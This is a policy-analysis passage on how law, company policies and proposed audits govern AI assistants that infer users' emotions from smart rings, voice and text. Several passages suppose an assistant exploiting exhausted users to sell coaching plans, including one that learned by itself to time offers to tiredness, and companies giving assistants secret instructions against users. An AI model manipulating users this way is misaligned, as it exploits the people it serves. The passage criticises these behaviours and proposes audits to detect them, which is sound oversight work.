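Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal reasons. Someone who connects a smart ring to their assistant for personal use is therefore not a deployer. They don't have to notify a partner whose voice the assistant overhears, though doing so might be useful.

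The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) don't say directly whether anyone else owes this notice when a person uses a device privately. One interpretation is that the assistant's company is only its provider. Nobody would then owe the notice under this rule, because the Act doesn't require providers to announce emotion recognition. The other is that the company is also a deployer, because it runs the service and decides what the system does with the readings. The guidelines allow a company to be both.

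One of the guidelines' examples supports the second interpretation. In it, a pop-up tells players before a computer game starts that the game is recording their faces and capturing their emotions. People often play games at home for fun, so the example makes most sense if the game company owes them the notice. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* similarly lists a wearable that infers mood among the systems whose deployers must inform people. The argument is stronger for an assistant that runs on the company's servers than for a device that makes all its inferences locally and sends nothing back.

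The AI Act requires the deployer to tell users clearly, no later than their first exposure, that emotion recognition is operating. The deployer doesn't have to give the reason or explain how the readings change the assistant's replies, so the notice can be very short. A pop-up during setup could satisfy the rule months before the night of the resignation email. The rule would end completely hidden sensing, but users might still not know what the sensing had changed.

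The GDPR also requires a company to tell people why it processes their data. Sleep and pulse readings will often count as health data, which a company normally needs explicit consent to process. A company that breaks the AI Act's notice rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### The gap for text

The table shows how the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would probably apply to three versions of the assistant.

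| | Employer's assistant with ring data | Personal assistant with ring data | Assistant that reads only text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it infer distress? | No, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Must someone tell the user about the inference? | Yes, if an exception applies | Probably the company that runs it | No, only that they are dealing with an AI |
| Do high-risk duties apply from December 2027? | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes, if it is meant to infer emotions | Not because it infers emotions |

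An employer could therefore use software to read its staff's messages and list the people who seem unhappy enough to leave, without breaking the ban on emotion recognition. The ban is the strongest protection, but it doesn't cover text, which often reveals the most about how people feel. The employer would still have to follow the GDPR, and the software could be high-risk for another reason, for example if the employer used it to decide promotions.

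The legal definition of emotion recognition is also narrower than the usual one. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, the American privacy organisation EPIC lists text among the common inputs to emotion recognition systems, alongside video, audio and bodily signals.

It makes practical sense to leave text out of the definition. An assistant that understands "I can't face Monday" has already inferred something about how the user feels, so including text could make almost every chatbot a high-risk system. Users also choose what they write to an assistant, though this argument is weaker at work, where people write to their colleagues and don't expect software to score their moods.

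Voice assistants are harder to classify because speech contains both words and biometric data. Under the European Commission's draft, language-based companions aren't automatically high-risk, but they may be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A company could transcribe the speech and discard the recording before the assistant used the transcript, as PAIR did. If the model processes the sound directly, as Sympatheia's does, it would be hard to show that the model responds only to the words.

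Other parts of the Act do apply to text. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation when this has the same effects. An assistant that waits until a user is exhausted to sell them a coaching plan might not violate either ban, because exhaustion isn't among the listed vulnerabilities and a court might not consider the price of the plan significant harm. Consumer law could still prohibit the sale.

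### China regulates companions

China's new rules focus on services that imitate people, whether or not those services use sensors. Five government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

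The Chinese measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating while offering emotional care or companionship. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains that they include text, image, audio and video services but exempt work assistants. The resignation case would therefore have almost opposite results in China and the EU. If the user asked a work assistant to draft the email, the EU would apply its strictest rule on emotion recognition, and the Chinese measures wouldn't apply. A text-only companion app asked to draft the same email would be fully subject to the Chinese measures but not to the EU's rules on emotion recognition.

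Chinese companion services must respond when users show extreme emotions and notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk. They must also avoid emotional manipulation. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) also reports a ban, for minors, on content that could trigger extreme emotional responses.

An earlier draft, from December 2025, explicitly told providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service. Singer and Sheehan (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, say the draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms. A duty to assess emotions could be much broader than a duty to respond to extreme ones, because a provider might have to monitor every user to fulfil it. But even the narrower duty requires some inference about users' emotions, since a provider can't respond to an extreme emotion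 without detecting it. Providers can usually do this from what users write, without wearable sensors.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no federal law that specifically regulates emotion recognition. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells smart rings directly to consumers. Protection therefore depends largely on the state and on the kind of data.

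Illinois's 2008 biometric law, one of the strictest, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the face or hand. The law doesn't list pulse, so it might restrict an assistant that maps its user's face but not one that reads the user's pulse from a smart ring.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) fits the resignation case better. It covers both vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data. A note that the user is distressed might count as information about mental health even if the assistant inferred the distress from an email. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the consumer requested, and separate written permission to sell it. But the Act doesn't protect people acting as employees, who get the most protection in the EU.

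Some states also protect neural data, but they define it differently. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. Skin conductance depends on nerves that control the sweat glands, so a lawyer could argue that it counts. That would be harder to argue for pulse, which also depends on fitness, temperature and other factors. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, so it would probably exclude both.

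American rules on medical devices depend heavily on what a company claims. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration largely leaves low-risk products alone if they promise only benefits such as better sleep or help with managing stress. A ring marketed as detecting depression or treating an anxiety disorder would normally fall outside this policy. As in the EU, companies therefore have a reason to choose their words carefully. Under this policy, the company in the resignation case could tell the user "your body is showing signs of stress" without first proving to the agency that its readings match how people feel.

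New laws on companion chatbots are closer to China's approach. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companion services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Neither is aimed at ordinary productivity tools.

New York's definition of a companion might lead cautious companies to tell their assistants not to ask about users' feelings, even as an alternative to sensing them. To qualify as a companion, a service must remember past conversations, ask emotional questions that go beyond the user's request, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that remembered its user and asked "Has something happened at work?" before drafting the email would be doing some of this. One such question wouldn't make it a companion, since the law also requires that a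 service be designed to simulate a human relationship.

### What companies forbid

Company policies can apply where the law doesn't. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbade customers from using its services to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows the EU's ban, but the rule was broader on paper. It applied to customers outside Europe, and it seems to have covered text as well, because it didn't mention biometric data. However, OpenAI can change its own policy, and people whose employers ignore it have no obvious way to enforce it.

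In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its facial analysis service meant to infer emotions, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across groups of people, and privacy. The decision applied to facial analysis and doesn't by itself stop a customer from connecting a smart ring to one of Microsoft's language models.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbade monitoring people without their consent and using biometrics without legally required consent, but it had no separate rule on emotions. An employer whose staff had signed a consent form could have argued that it was following the policy, even if the staff had little choice about signing.

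Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models focuses more on how a model should treat its user than on sensors. It instructs Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses and to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This guidance would bar the assistant from taking advantage of the user's tiredness to argue against the resignation, but would probably allow it to mention the short night openly.

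OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first and ordinarily treats a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what they want. In the resignation case, an assistant that followed it would give the request for an email more weight than the ring's data. The Model Spec also lists care and human agency among its values, so the assistant could still briefly suggest waiting until morning.

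These policies are hard to enforce. A model provider may never learn that a customer's prompt contains a stress score, since a number between −1 and 1 looks like any other number. The provider could search for instructions such as "adapt to the user's emotional state", but that would mean inspecting customers' prompts, which may contain the sensitive readings the policy is meant to protect.

### Forbidding detection and requiring it

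Some laws restrict systems that detect feelings, while others require companies to notice when someone is in danger. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. California requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users, which may mean the chatbots have to look for signs of distress.

These duties mostly concern what people say, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. If a user writes that they plan to kill themselves, a company can respond without measuring their pulse or keeping a general record of their moods. Companies therefore can't reasonably cite the duty to detect suicidal users to justify linking every user's smart ring.

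A duty to respond to "extreme emotions" is more likely to encourage broad monitoring. Fury at a manager could be extreme without being dangerous, and a company that fears punishment for missing a crisis may lower its threshold until it flags many people who are merely upset. Since crises are rare, most of those alerts would be false. False alerts matter more when a rule makes the company contact a relative than when it requires the company to refer users to crisis services, as New York's and California's rules do.

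The EU's workplace ban will sometimes prevent a person from getting support, because an employer can't use a wristband to look for depression among its staff, even if it wants to help. But such devices detect feelings poorly, and an employer could easily use the results against someone, so the ban probably prevents more harm than it causes. It also doesn't stop a colleague from asking how someone is, or an assistant from giving a helpline number to an employee who writes that they want to die.

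The resignation email wouldn't trigger any duty to respond to a crisis. The user has said nothing about self-harm, and wanting to leave a job isn't an extreme emotion. If they had added "I can't go on like this", a companion service would have to decide whether they were talking about the job or about suicide, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask.

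## What oversight would sensing assistants need?

Current laws mostly govern where a company may infer feelings and what it must tell users. None of them requires a company to show that reading data from a smart ring helps users more than asking them how they are. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks based on audit experience, argues that the lack of such checks is the main cause of failure in real incidents. It says systems discriminate because no process required anyone to test their fairness before release, and that better testing could have prevented this. Even faultless testing couldn't make it possible to tell from a pulse whether someone is angry or excited, but it would expose that limit before the product reached users.

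### Tests before release

A company should first have to state the purpose of the sensing narrowly enough for an auditor to check. "Suggesting a later sending time after a short night" would qualify, but "personalising your experience" is too broad because almost any change to a reply would count. A narrow purpose guards against secondary use, since a company that later used the sleep data to sell something would be breaking a specific promise. The requirement wouldn't rule out bad purposes, since a company can state those clearly too.

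The second requirement is to test the detector's estimates in daily life against what users say they feel. Quan and colleagues' trial of PAIR, which compared its estimates with users' own ratings, is a good model, but it had only 19 participants, with an average age of 25, and none was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. A test before release would need many more people, with enough from each group of users to find differences in error rates that an average hides. If a detector wrongly flags about 20% of calm moments, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 calm moments per group, each from a different person, so ten groups would need about 2,500 people. A large company could easily afford this once, but it would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the detector.

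The company should also have to show that sensing works better than asking users how they feel. The randomised trial proposed earlier would need only about 134 people. Most features that companies release without measurable benefit don't collect a record of the user's body, so a stricter requirement for sensing seems reasonable. If sensing helps a particular group, such as people who struggle to name their feelings, but not the average user, a fair compromise would be to let the company release it for that group.

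### Showing what the signals changed

Sensing that users can't notice needs a visible sign, and a general notice during setup isn't enough. Wei and colleagues recommend a permanent indicator whenever an assistant has access to bodily signals, and a clear sign when it uses them to adapt a reply. They want the sign to describe the flow of data, not the system's uncertain guess about the user's state. This fits the evidence that people who are told they are stressed may come to believe it. In the resignation case, a line under the draft could read "Used last night's sleep data to suggest sending this tomorrow", without mentioning distress.

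With a sign like this, users still have to rely on the company's account of what changed. If the adaptation were inspectable, they could check for themselves, for example by tapping the line to see the reply the model writes without the ring's data. The second reply might differ only in its suggestion, or it might be much blunter. But a language model can give different replies to identical requests, so one pair may differ by chance. An auditor would have to compare hundreds of pairs to find out what the signals usually change.

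Many users will stop reading the signs after a week, and those who do read them may still be influenced.

### What a non-sensed mode has to remove

Some users will want the assistant without the sensing, and Wei and colleagues argue that they should be able to turn the sensing off during a conversation without losing the service. Withholding the ring's data from the model is not enough if the model is still instructed to infer the user's state and adapt its tone. It will base its inferences on other information, such as the user's choice of words, the hour and last week's conversation. The instruction may also lead it to invent a state. In Wei and colleagues' preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion about twice as often when the model had the instruction but no data as when it had neither.

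If turning off sensing removed only the sensor data, the assistant would keep guessing the user's state from weaker evidence. A real non-sensed mode also removes the instruction to infer that state and any stored inferences from earlier sensing.

If a designer set the valence and arousal numbers in Sympatheia's prompt to zero instead of removing them, the model would probably treat the user as emotionally neutral, and might reply to someone in tears as if they were calm. Dindar and colleagues avoid this by leaving the numbers out when they have no estimate. Their model also infers feeling from the sound of speech, so to stop doing this, a voice assistant of this kind would need to switch to a transcript or a different model. It could still respond to feelings that users put into words.

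### Corrections, storage and sales targets

Letting users correct an assistant's inferences addresses wrong readings, and *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* argues that no improvement in detectors could replace this. People who label the same emotional expression often disagree. Adding labellers removes some of the disagreement, but some remains however many there are, so a system can be very confident in a label and still not have recovered what the feeling meant. The paper argues that a system shouldn't have the final say about something it can't recover, and concludes that the person who has the feeling should have it. These disagreements are between observers, so they don't directly show how well a system could predict a user's own report. The conclusion is still sound because, as the paper also points out, the user knows much more about the situation.

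PAIR asked for a correction whenever users rated its understanding of them at 4 or less out of 7, and carried the corrections into later conversations. Users corrected the names of emotions, but also the context, what PAIR remembered and the kind of help they wanted. Their mood fell by about 0.3 points on average in sessions with a correction and rose by about 0.6 in the others. The corrections probably didn't cause the fall, since people make them when a conversation is already going badly. A company could therefore use the number of corrections as an early warning of conversations going badly, though this would miss users who believe a wrong reading and don't correct it.

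Processing readings on the user's phone protects the data from thieves and from any buyer of the company. It protects the user much less if the phone then sends the word "distressed" to a model on the company's servers, because that inference is more sensitive than the pulse reading. Software on the phone could instead determine whether to suggest sending a message later, and transmit only that instruction. Even the instruction reveals a little about the user. The software can also use the readings to pick the best moment to sell the user a coaching plan, without sending the readings anywhere.

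Keeping readings only briefly limits how much can leak. A company doesn't need to keep months of readings to calculate a user's baseline. A phone can store the number of nights recorded, the average and the standard deviation, update all three each morning and delete the night's reading. Deleting a reading doesn't undo its effect on models the company has already trained with it.

Keeping the readings away from advertising and engagement targets is difficult. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and recording the reasons for each decision. Lange acknowledges a weakness in this proposal, because training an assistant to keep people using it makes the commercial interest part of how it replies, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice.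 A model trained this way could learn to exploit tired users even if the advertising department never saw their sleep records. The company would therefore also have to exclude conversations that used sensing from any training that rewards purchases or time spent in the app.

### Logs and incident reports

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the model received. Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals were available, when the model got them and which instructions about adapting were active. The instructions matter as much as the signals, because a company can use the fact that someone slept only four hours to suggest sending a message later or to pick out an easy customer. Users can't normally see these instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company may violate the duty of loyalty the law expects of human agents if it gives its AI agent secret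 instructions that conflict with the user's.

Companies should also have to report serious incidents, such as a false alarm sent to a user's relative or a note about distress that reached an employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists common failures of such reporting in healthcare, including delays, incomplete data and events that nobody can trace from one system to another. Tracing events would be a particular problem with sensing assistants because one company may make the ring, another the stress classifier and a third the assistant, and each could truthfully report that its own part worked as designed.

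Incident reports also depend on someone noticing an incident. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, point out that many emotional harms build up over weeks or months, with no single message that a moderator or a standard safety test would flag. If a user gradually stops confiding in friends because the assistant is easier to talk to, there is nothing to report on any particular day. Lange argues that companies have a duty to look for such patterns across many users, and that a company that could look but doesn't is at fault even if it would have found nothing. Lange concedes that this duty also gives companies power over users, because companies must observe users more closely to fulfil it.

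The same conflict affects logs. A complete log of every reading, instruction and reply would be very useful to an auditor, but it would also be the permanent record of the user's emotions that short retention is meant to prevent. Vadnere and Lonarkar proposed storing emotions as scores in an assistant's memory, along with the user's original words so that someone can check the scores later. A user who wants an episode forgotten needs both the score and the words deleted.

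Several measures would ease the conflict. Millions of users may share one set of instructions, so the company can store them once and record only a version number with each reply. It can log that the model used sleep data without recording how long the user slept. The user's phone can keep the exact values for a few weeks, and the user can release them in a dispute. For more detailed checks, the company could keep full logs for volunteers only. If one in a thousand of its 10 million users agreed, an auditor would have 10,000 people to study. But volunteers may differ from other users, and an auditor can't tell from a log without values whether a reading was right.

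### A randomised audit

An auditor doesn't need to see anyone's pulse to find out whether sensing changes what people do. Suppose an assistant sometimes offers users a paid coaching plan. The auditor takes 20,000 users who have turned sensing on and agreed to occasional tests, and switches a random half of them to the non-sensed mode for a month. In this invented example, 12.0% of those with sensing on accept the offer, compared with 10.8% of the others.

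Even without any effect of sensing, two random groups would rarely buy at exactly the same rate. The standard error shows how much the gap tends to vary by chance:

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.108 × 0.892) ÷ 10,000] ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points

The gap of 1.2 points is about 2.7 times the standard error. If sensing made no difference, a gap at least this big would appear in fewer than one audit in a hundred, so chance is an unlikely cause. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. With only 1,000 users in each group, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Outside auditors therefore need access to a company's real users to get a large enough sample.

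An auditor comparing users with sensing on and off has to count everyone in each group, including those who never saw an offer, because sensing may work by changing who sees one and when. The comparison also fails if the assistant is still told to infer users' states in the "off" group.

The result shows that sensing sells about 120 more plans per 10,000 users. It doesn't show whether those users were exploited or whether the assistant had become better at finding people who needed coaching. To distinguish these, the auditor could ask the buyers three months later whether they were glad they had bought the plan. Suppose everyone answers:

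| | Sensing on | Sensing off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Bought the plan | 1,200 | 1,080 | 120 |
| Later regretted it | 252 | 162 | 90 |
| Later endorsed it | 948 | 918 | 30 |

Sensing added 90 regretted purchases and only 30 endorsed ones. Most buyers in both groups are happy, so a company could still advertise that 79% of the customers it reached with sensing endorsed their purchase. If 174 people in the first group had regretted buying instead of 252, sales would be the same, but sensing would have added 12 regretted purchases and 108 endorsed ones, and the feature would look helpful.

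Many people wouldn't answer a survey about whether they regret a purchase, so the auditor should also compare refunds and cancellations. The auditor should survey people who didn't buy as well, since some may wish they had. An outside body should ask the questions, because the assistant could influence the answers. Low regret is weaker evidence than high regret, since people often come to terms with bad decisions.

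An average can also hide an effect on exhausted users. An auditor could check for this by having each phone report only whether its owner had slept for less than five hours before the offer. The auditor would then learn one fact about each person instead of seeing a month of readings.

### A duty of loyalty

An audit can show that a company took advantage of its users, but someone still has to decide that this is wrong. One proposal is to treat the company as a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interest because that person depends on them, as a client depends on a lawyer. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, suggested extending the idea to online services that people trust with sensitive information. Such a company could not use the information against its users' interests, even if its terms of service never promised not to. Balkin thought the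 duties should vary with the service and the dependence it encourages, so a search engine would owe its users less than a doctor owes patients.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) makes the best-known criticism. Khan and Pozen argue that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as advertisers are its only paying customers, the company has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen add that doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook doesn't need to track people to connect them with their friends. They also fear that the comforting label "fiduciary" would distract lawmakers from the business model and market power that cause much of the harm.

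Some of this applies less to assistants, because many users pay for them and because assistants give individual advice, as lawyers do, which Facebook's network mostly didn't. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that companies take on a fiduciary's responsibilities when they design an agent to behave like an adviser. But a company that sells subscriptions still profits when people find it hard to leave. The point about unnecessary information also applies strongly to an assistant that reads a user's pulse to write emails.

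Lange answers Khan and Pozen by limiting the duty to assistants that people use and rely on over time, and by proposing it as an addition to regulation. In fiduciary law, a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds. Similarly, a company that let sales targets shape how its assistant uses sleep data would be in breach before anyone proved harm. This is valuable because gradual harms are hard to prove. Lange would require a company to eliminate such a conflict if it can, otherwise to prevent it from influencing its decisions, and if it can do neither, to stop the activity. A company could stop sensing with little loss, because the assistant works without it.

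Loyalty could become an argument for more sensing. Erickson expects a loyal agent to adjust its behaviour when a user shows signs of distress, and Lange wants companies to watch for harm that develops slowly. A company could cite either to justify reading everyone's pulse, but it could do most of what they both want using only users' words.

Balkin thought that courts could recognise the duty, or that legislators and regulators could spell it out. Relying on courts has been unpromising. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* pointed out that no court had identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argued that the idea's value was as a model for legislation. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, includes a 2025 North Carolina bill that would create a duty of loyalty for chatbots, but lists it only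 as introduced. A statute could also let users sue. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington State's new chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets them sue over breaches of its own rules. Few people would sue over a coaching plan they regret, so a regulator that could act for thousands of users at once would matter more.

### Standards, licences and bans

Engineers who want to build sensing assistants responsibly already have some guidance. The *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014-2024), from the international engineering association IEEE, covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate feelings, from development to retirement. In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, 7014.1, for general-purpose assistants and companions. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard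 for AI companions*, about 70 experts wrote the extension's 29 recommendations, which include protecting emotional and biometric data and designing for well-being instead of time spent in the app.

Both documents are free to read, and nobody has to follow them. A hospital or school could require compliance in its contracts, and the lab hopes courts will use the extension as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. Andrew McStay, who chaired the group that wrote the extension, doesn't think such standards are enough. In *Emulated Empathy* (2025), he argues for combining them with regulation.

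Licensing would make approval compulsory before release. *Feeling Machines* (2025) proposes certifying emotional AI in critical areas such as healthcare and education, much as regulators check medical devices, with regular outside audits overseen by national authorities. A regulator could then withdraw the licence of a company that hid its error rates. But a licence for a particular model could be out of date within months. It would be better to license the sensing function, meaning the signals it uses, its purpose and the changes it may make, and to require a new test when an update might affect them. Licensing would also favour large companies that can afford the trials, and users might take the licence as proof that the readings are right. Licensing seems worth these drawbacks for an assistant that contacts relatives when it infers a crisis, but not for one that only mentions that a user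 slept too little.

Banning specific uses suits cases in which a more accurate detector wouldn't make the practice acceptable, such as an employer looking for unhappy workers or an advertiser looking for people at their weakest. Regulators then don't have to argue about accuracy. But a ban also rules out some helpful uses, and it doesn't address the slow harms that Ifländer and colleagues describe, which can come from uses that everyone considers legitimate.

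| | Who could enforce it | Where it works best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Courts and regulators, if a statute creates the duty | Conflicts of interest that no specific rule foresaw | Uncertainty until the first cases |
| IEEE standards | Customers, through contracts | Companies that want to do well | Companies that don't |
| Licensing | A national regulator | Systems whose mistakes could do serious harm | High costs and frequent model updates |
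| Bans by use | Regulators, usually with fines | Uses that would be wrong even with perfect readings | Harm from permitted uses |

Some bans would be much easier to enforce than others. If a company sold advertisers access to stressed users, there would be contracts, invoices and staff at two or more companies who knew about it. If an assistant had learned by itself to present its company's offers when users were tired, there might be no document showing this, and a regulator would need the power to order a randomised audit.
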